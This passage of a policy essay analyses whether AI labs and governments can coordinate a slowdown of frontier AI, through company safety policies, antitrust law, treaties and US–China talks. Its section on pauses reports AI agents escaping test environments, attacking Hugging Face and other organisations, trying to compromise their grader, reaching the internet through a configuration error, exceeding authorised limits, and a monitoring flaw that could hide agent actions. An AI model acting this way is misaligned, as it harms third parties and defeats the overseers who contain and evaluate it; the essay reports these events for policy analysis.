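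AI also lacks the cheap substitute that made a ban on CFCs affordable. The equivalent would be a way to build AI that is much safer and nearly as capable, preferably one that today's leading companies could sell. If researchers found one, a treaty could get slower countries and companies to adopt it. Until then, agreeing to limit AI means giving up something valuable, as agreeing to limit fossil fuels did in 1997.

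Barrett recommended separate climate agreements for individual gases and industries, each enforced in the way that suited it, instead of one negotiation over everything. In 2016 members of the Montreal Protocol made such an agreement for hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that had replaced many CFCs. Governments could agree first on one dangerous use of AI, or on the security of model weights, where each government has less to gain by cheating. Such agreements would be easier to keep than a general pause in AI development, but they might not affect the race to develop AI.

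The largest difference is how much a country can gain by cheating. In the treaty of two, suppose a country can race for a year before its rival notices and responds. It gets 3 in that year and nothing afterwards, while keeping the deal brings 1 every year, so it keeps the deal if it expects it to last more than three years. If a year's head start were worth another 50, the deal would have to last more than 53 years. If the head start were decisive, even a permanent deal might not be worth keeping. A country that secretly made CFCs could sell some cheap refrigerators, and Canada saved some money on its emissions, but neither could use its gains to dominate the other members.

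## Whether AI companies can restrain themselves without outside enforcement

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a written promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals did (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Such a promise is a good test of whether a company can restrain itself, because it is hardest to keep when competitors carry on. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to pause under those conditions.

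### Anthropic's new conditions

Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The old policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that the total risk from all developers matters more, and that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

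The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to doing alone. An appendix describes when Anthropic would wait. The first two promises in the table apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The last row follows from what the other rows leave out and does not appear in the appendix.

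| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
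| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is level or close behind | No delay |

The promise in the top row is fairly easy to keep, since a company with a long lead can wait without losing it. The promise in the second row resembles the behavior of a player in a stag hunt, who cooperates if the others do, but a single careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic has promised nothing for the bottom row, which is the situation people worry about when they talk about a race. It also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. Anthropic agrees with much of the argument for institutions, and writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant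 developers.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. It also accepts that Anthropic had let people think the company was binding itself. A commenter replied that the old text read as unconditional, so the change was "massive". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also says the old policy contained a commitment to pause. But if Anthropic could rewrite the promise whenever keeping it became too burdensome, rivals never had much reason to rely on it.

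The new version has some merit. A conditional promise gives competitors a reason to improve their own precautions, which an unconditional one doesn't. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to seek outside reviews of these reports, which would help others see what it was doing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors.

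*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival fitted that description, and few companies think their closest rival is more responsible than they are.

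### Pauses that followed break-ins

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the agents tried to compromise the system that was grading them. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The company paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

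In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company paused training again and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found several flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests. The table also includes the postponement Lotz reported in November.

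| Decision | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training on GPT-6 Astra | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | A little over two weeks |
| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits | Planned October release dropped |
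| Anthropic postpones pre-training its next model | Safety and security concerns | Until at least January |

The first three decisions followed incidents, and the companies did not attribute any of them to a threshold set in advance. An incident gives a company selfish reasons to stop, because its agents might attack somebody else, the victims might sue, and customers might leave. Its pause is therefore little evidence of whether it would keep a promise that it could benefit from breaking. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on test results and gave up a planned release. But a model that ignores its limits may also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it.

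It is also hard to show that any company lost its place because of these pauses. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If OpenAI's nearest rival had been six months behind, the pause would have used up about 6 percent of the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote in mid-September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and beating OpenAI "at its own game". But he pointed to Anthropic's profits and its plans to sell shares, which took much longer than two weeks to develop. Anthropic's postponement into January could be a harder test, particularly if a competitor releases a much better model in the meantime.

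The record therefore shows that companies have stopped on their own when they had frightening evidence about their models and could fix the problem fairly quickly. But making a far more capable model safe might take a year, and a company would have to wait while its rivals, who had seen no such evidence about their own models, carried on.

### What the chief executives agreed to

The employees who asked the US government in July for help with tools for a slowdown seem to have doubted that companies could do this alone. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), called for an international effort but didn't ask their employers to slow down. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools before the government got involved. He also valued the letter for creating common knowledge, where everybody knows about the concern and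 knows that the others know. Common knowledge could help a lot in a stag hunt.

Amodei's essay in September added to common knowledge but produced few commitments. Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed in the right direction and linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors and mechanisms to make the idea "more than just talk", but didn't want a handful of companies to control AI. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

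Altman matched the offer to let outsiders watch, but no chief executive said how much slower his company would go, so an evaluator inside OpenAI would have no promised pace to check. Outside evaluators can still find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they hadn't verified the repairs.

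Critics doubted the motives behind Amodei's essay. Karpf thinks the industry shouldn't police itself, and notes that Amodei is ahead in the race he proposes to slow. Musk's companies also rent data centre capacity to Anthropic, according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This gives rivals a reason to ask whether the pace Amodei wants would mostly suit Anthropic, though it doesn't show that he was insincere.

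On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company is supposed to monitor its models' capabilities, assign verification to an internal team, accept an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee it all. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary, notes that the text is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and has no deadlines or penalties. It also argues that the signatories were already doing all four things.

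If that is right, Downs and his colleagues' objection to arms treaties applies here too, because all six companies could comply perfectly without changing anything. The accord mentions that its measures might later become law. AI Central suspects the companies of writing rules that they already meet and that smaller competitors can't afford. A legislature could also start from the list and make it stricter, but Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX" earlier that month (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

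### Why a joint pause may be illegal

If the companies went further and agreed to stop training for six months, they might violate the US Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reasons, and an agreement to limit output is a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

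A company that pauses alone makes no agreement, so it runs little legal risk, but it also achieves little if everyone else continues. To make a joint pause work, companies would have to commit to it, notify each other when a model fails a test, check that everyone has stopped, and penalise anyone who hasn't. Felstead points out that these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Hiring a shared auditor that signs a separate contract with each company is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

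Even if a court did weigh benefits against harm, it might refuse to count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Judges might treat the risk of a global catastrophe differently, but a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation in which the other side can win three times its losses.

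Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after Amodei published his essay. They claim that he and the executives who replied to him made an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)). They accept that AI development should slow down, but object to the companies arranging it among themselves. In November, Mathur-Ashton's *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (2026) reported that a judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling doesn't settle whether there was an agreement, and public statements of support seem a weak basis for one. Still, the companies are in court over a slowdown even though they never set its terms.

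Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more welcoming and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. One of his predecessors, Jonathan Kanter, thought legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

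Kanter and Felstead may both be right, since they are mostly discussing different things. In 2014 the two agencies announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance could cover the results of safety tests, but Mondaq warns that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One recalled that industries had often used safety as an excuse for rules that suppressed competition.

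That history is a good reason to be careful, but the promises companies can lawfully make alone are the ones that competition makes hardest to keep. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require all frontier developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since companies that stop to obey a law aren't conspiring with each other.

### What legislators have made compulsory

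Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York law already requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summaries of their tests, and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. Illinois has also passed an act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. Under the act, developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

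The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

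The size of a fine greatly affects whether it deters a company. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion could earn an extra €100 million by skipping a legally required precaution. The largest European fine would be €1.5 billion, so it would deter the company if the chance of having to pay was more than one in fifteen. A $1 million fine from New York wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every violation, although the company might still worry about its reputation.

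Governments can also use older laws. The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. AI Central reports that the agency plans to compel executives to testify about how they contained their agents and what they disclosed. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's permission to look inside the company, but the FTC can take a company to court for ignoring its demands.

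All these rules would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model or break its published safety promises unnoticed. They don't make the company wait for its rivals to become safe, or limit how fast it trains its next model. The Commission comes closest, because it can take a dangerous model off the European market, but the developer could keep training and using it in the United States.

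## Whether governments can build institutions for AI in time

Because no country's law can bind both American and Chinese developers, people have proposed several kinds of international body. Most of the proposals copy an existing organisation, and each is meant to address a different kind of coordination failure.

### Bodies modelled on existing ones

A scientific panel would help most if governments disagree about the facts. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has summarised research for governments since 1988. If a government is racing only because it underestimates the danger, a report it trusts could persuade it to slow down without a treaty. But agreeing on the facts may not be enough. Simon Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, points out that governments still find it difficult to act on climate change despite a fairly clear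 scientific consensus. A country can accept the science and still prefer that other countries make the emissions cuts.

An inspectorate would deal with hidden cheating, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could check AI work in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They would install special hardware in data centres and build one shared site, verified by both sides, that could analyse sensitive records without exposing them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, also recommends starting verification with computing power.

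The best objection is that the nuclear agency has never had to do the hardest part of this job, which is fully inspecting the most powerful countries. Its full inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the two most powerful countries, and neither has yet agreed to a limit on AI that inspectors could check.

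A joint laboratory would try to end the race by having governments build the most advanced models together. The proposal is based on CERN, the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded near Geneva in 1954. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with five teams, maximum enmity, a skill level of 2 and no knowledge of anyone's capability. If three of the teams merged, the chance would fall to 33 percent. If governments instead founded a new laboratory and all five teams kept going, there would be six teams and the chance would rise to 67 percent.

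CERN's members could join without giving up much, because basic physics involves few commercial or military secrets. A joint AI laboratory would make the race safer only if its members closed or merged their own projects, so it would also need an inspectorate to check that they had.

A club of certified countries would tackle free riding. An international body would assess how well each country regulates its AI developers, and members would trade chips and AI services only with countries that passed. Civil aviation has a similar system. A UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States refuses new routes to airlines from countries whose supervision it considers inadequate.

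Such a club would struggle if the United States stayed out. Suppose it had 20 members, and each would lose 3 units a year by banning American chips and models, while the United States would lose 1 unit a year per member, or 20 in total. If accepting the club's limits would cost the United States 30 units a year, it would rather stay out. Each member would then be losing 3 units a year to a ban that had failed, and would have a reason to drop it.

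### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for a negotiated slowdown, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement called Plan A. The project offers this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests.

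In *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the two countries first declare their computing infrastructure, then stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. When research resumes, each side can see the other's methods. New chips go only to licensed data centres that both sides audit, and inspectors trace existing chips through sales records. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. Alexander wrote some of the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he explains the reasoning more fully than the announcement does.

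Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling that both countries would raise together. In the mid-2030s the ceiling would stop at about the level of the best human experts. People would then use systems at that level, locked inside guarded data centres, to work on making stronger ones safe.

The plan allows some development to continue because its designers expect any deal to break down eventually. They also think a country that hid the other 1.5 percent of its chips could gain a decisive advantage after a little more than a decade. They expect secret projects to become easier as chips and algorithms improve. Under different assumptions, Gan's model predicts that a pause would last much less than a decade.

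Plan A punishes a breach of the deal with "mutually assured compute destruction". In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its equipment before they could use it. The same would happen to the American sites in Mongolia.

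*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes, which is probably the most serious objection. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards models that learn on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two leaders threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban.

A penalty that large does little to settle such disputes. Suppose the new method would do 5 units of harm to the United States, and destroying the data centres would do 100 units of harm to each country. The United States wouldn't carry out the threat, and China would know it. The threat could deter only a breach that risked more than 100 units of harm. Countries would also worry about signing. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States did, it might gain by triggering the destruction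 for reasons unrelated to safety.

One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better way to settle disputes. This is a fair defence of the plan's aims. But governments would want to know how disputes would end before making their economies so vulnerable, and any tie-breaking rule would tend to favour one of them.

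Dave Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspections can't give either state a reason to stay in the deal as leaders and the balance of power change. The scenario assumes that China will want an agreement because it is losing. The critic who raised the problem of disputes puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that China will see itself as losing, since it leads in batteries, robots and much else. Monitoring the data centres would also let governments see most of what people do with AI, which could include most of what they do at work.

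### How long treaties have taken

The table shows how many calendar years after the first prominent warning each agreement opened for signature and took effect. The last column shows how long formal negotiations took.

| Agreement | First warning | Years to signature | Years to entry into force | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1974: chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | 13 | 15 | 9 months |
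| UN climate convention | 1965: scientific advisers warn President Johnson | 27 | 29 | 16 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | The same | 33 | 40 | About 3 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945: atomic bombs destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 23 | 25 | About 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915: Germany uses chlorine at Ypres | 78 | 82 | About 13 years |

The starting dates are debatable, and the one for chemical weapons makes governments look slower than they were, because they agreed to ban the use of poison gas in 1925. For AI, a reasonable starting date is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. A treaty that moved as fast as the Montreal Protocol would open for signature in 2036 and take effect in 2038. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030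 if governments did nothing.

AI has been improving on a much shorter timescale. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. In January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that the length of tasks models can complete 50 percent of the time had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

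If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow nearly fivefold during negotiations as short as the Montreal Protocol's and about 500-fold during three years of talks. The trend may not last that long, and a model that can do a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But the models that negotiators set out to limit could easily be obsolete by the time they reached an agreement.

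A country's lead may be just as brief. Anthropic's April 2026 model, Mythos Preview, found nearly 300 flaws in the Firefox browser, while an earlier Anthropic model had found about 20. Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models would reach similar abilities in six to twelve months.

The negotiations column is more encouraging than the rest of the table, because most of the delay came before governments started to negotiate. An agreement with few parties can also take effect quickly, as the partial test ban did in October 1963, two months after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it. A US president can make some agreements without the Senate's approval, though the next president can abandon those more easily. Three years of negotiation might be just quick enough to meet the scenario's 2030 date, but only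 if governments started soon and engineers developed the verification equipment at the same time. Alexander says the equipment would take one or two years.

### Whether governments need a crisis first

Chesterman doubts that governments will start building institutions for AI soon, because "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". The First World War led to the League of Nations, and the Second to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

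The hotline between Washington and Moscow fits this pattern. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on public radio, partly because it was faster. The two governments signed an agreement for a direct link in June 1963 and opened it in August, ten months after the crisis. They used a teleprinter line so that each side could read and translate messages carefully.

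The economist Thomas Schelling and others had suggested such a link before the crisis, and the crisis led governments to adopt it. Alexander hopes Plan A will likewise be an idea already worked out when a crisis makes governments willing to act. But the hotline was also easy to accept, because neither side had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and neither could gain much by cheating.

A crisis can also fail to produce an institution. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed a year after Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency wasn't founded until 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968.

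Chesterman recognises the Montreal Protocol as a case of swift action, but it is only a partial exception, because British scientists had alarmed the public in May 1985 by reporting a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol without a deadly disaster and before researchers had confirmed that CFCs were to blame. They had also agreed on a framework for cooperation two months before the report, so they already had somewhere to negotiate. A frightening measurement might be enough to prompt governments to act on AI too, if they trusted whoever made it.

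Chesterman notes that worries about cybersecurity after Mythos Preview were changing attitudes in mid-2026, and that the Trump administration has since arranged for the government to examine frontier models before release. The scheme is voluntary and its tests are classified. People who wait for something worse are betting that the first real disaster will change minds without being too severe to recover from.

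### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the time, says the American experts wanted to discuss safety and their Chinese counterparts wanted to discuss export controls. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí* reports that both governments included the agreement in their summaries of the meeting.

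Before President Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, American officials wanted to see whether the two countries should set up a channel for discussing AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", which he described only as "standard" (The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*, 2026). They signed nothing on AI (Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026).

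When Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. Earlier that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to his Chinese counterpart that the two countries notify each other of dangers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). The governments then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).

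Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that for the channel to work, each country would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and probably hire technical staff.

Suppose an AI agent from an American laboratory shuts down a Chinese hospital. If the attack was deliberate, retaliating is worth 6 to China because it discourages another attack. If it was an accident, retaliating leaves China 10 worse off because it starts a needless conflict. China does better by retaliating if it thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is above 62.5 percent. The American government could lower that estimate by telling China it was an accident, but it would say the same thing if it had ordered the attack. It would therefore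 have to offer evidence, such as the laboratory's records. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. Some reports, such as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails". That phrase seems to paraphrase an interview Trump gave NBC. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters, reports that he called guardrails a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions. The next day Trump promised "joint guardrails", again without details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

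Bessent was more specific, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence that China agreed to it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry said that AI should stay under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems, according to Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

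It is also unclear whether the agreement would require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The United States and China kept competing throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on military AI wouldn't affect the contest for supremacy. Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

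### The United Nations and the G20

Most countries take no part in these talks. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries, all wealthy, belonged to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred belonged to none. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that year, led to two new bodies that include every country.

One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which first met in July 2026. The General Assembly has asked it for a report every year. The other is a global dialogue, where governments, companies and researchers discuss how to govern AI. Both can inform and persuade, but neither can make binding rules. Chesterman recalls that when UN members discussed more ambitious designs in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money".

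He also thinks bodies made up of states will struggle because private companies make many of the most important decisions, such as what to build and when to release it. In the Compact, states committed to following international law in regulating technology, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. States still have strong powers over companies when they choose to use them. His main example is American control of chip exports.

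The G20, a group of large economies, may produce even less. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that American officials decided to press the other members not to create new bodies for governing AI. Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and safety. The leaders are due to meet in Florida on 14 and 15 December 2026, and Washington has narrowed the agenda to a few economic priorities, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026).

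Trump and Xi could have their fourth meeting of the year there, Ng reported in November (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). Trump later said that China would send someone but didn't say who (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026)).

### Which of these are institutions

Few of these arrangements have the lasting rules that an institution needs.

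| Arrangement | What exists | Institution or talks? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command statement, 2024 | A sentence in both governments' summaries | A weak institution at most, since nobody can check it |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | A plan to keep meeting | Talks |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | An agreement to set one up | Talks, until it has reporting rules and staff |
| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Bessent's account and a general Chinese statement | Talks |
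| UN scientific panel | Members, a mandate and a duty to report | An institution that can change what governments know |
| UN global dialogue | Regular meetings open to all members | A weak institution, as a place to negotiate |
| American chip controls | National rules with penalties | An institution, but one side imposed it on the other |

The chip controls have the strongest enforcement of any measure in the table, and governments use them to try to win the AI race. The controls also give China a reason to treat any safety talks as a chance to get them lifted.

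The case for starting with talks is that governments have to settle many small issues before they can agree on a large one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do at home. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, learning that the other is also afraid could change what each does. Talks also produce contacts and draft texts that negotiators can use when a crisis or a new leader makes agreement possible.

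History gives this some support. The 1985 framework on ozone contained no limits on CFCs, and governments added them two and a half years later. The hotline agreement came less than two months before the partial test ban, although negotiators had been working on a test ban for years. Chesterman notes that human rights law also began with undemanding commitments that many countries accepted. The 1992 climate convention took the same approach but was less successful than the ozone framework.

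McGuire thinks talks with China will lead nowhere because China's first priority is to catch up. After the September summit, he said its limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow, though he accepts that dialogue can help both governments understand the risks. His experience in 2024 is a good reason not to delay safety rules at home during the talks, but a weaker reason to avoid talking, since a notification channel would be useful even if both countries meant to keep racing.

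The next few meetings should show whether the talks are making progress. The two governments could agree on which incidents to report, name the officials who will respond, and test the channel with an exercise. These steps would not slow the race, but a government that won't report an escaped AI agent to its rival is unlikely to let that rival's inspectors into its data centres.
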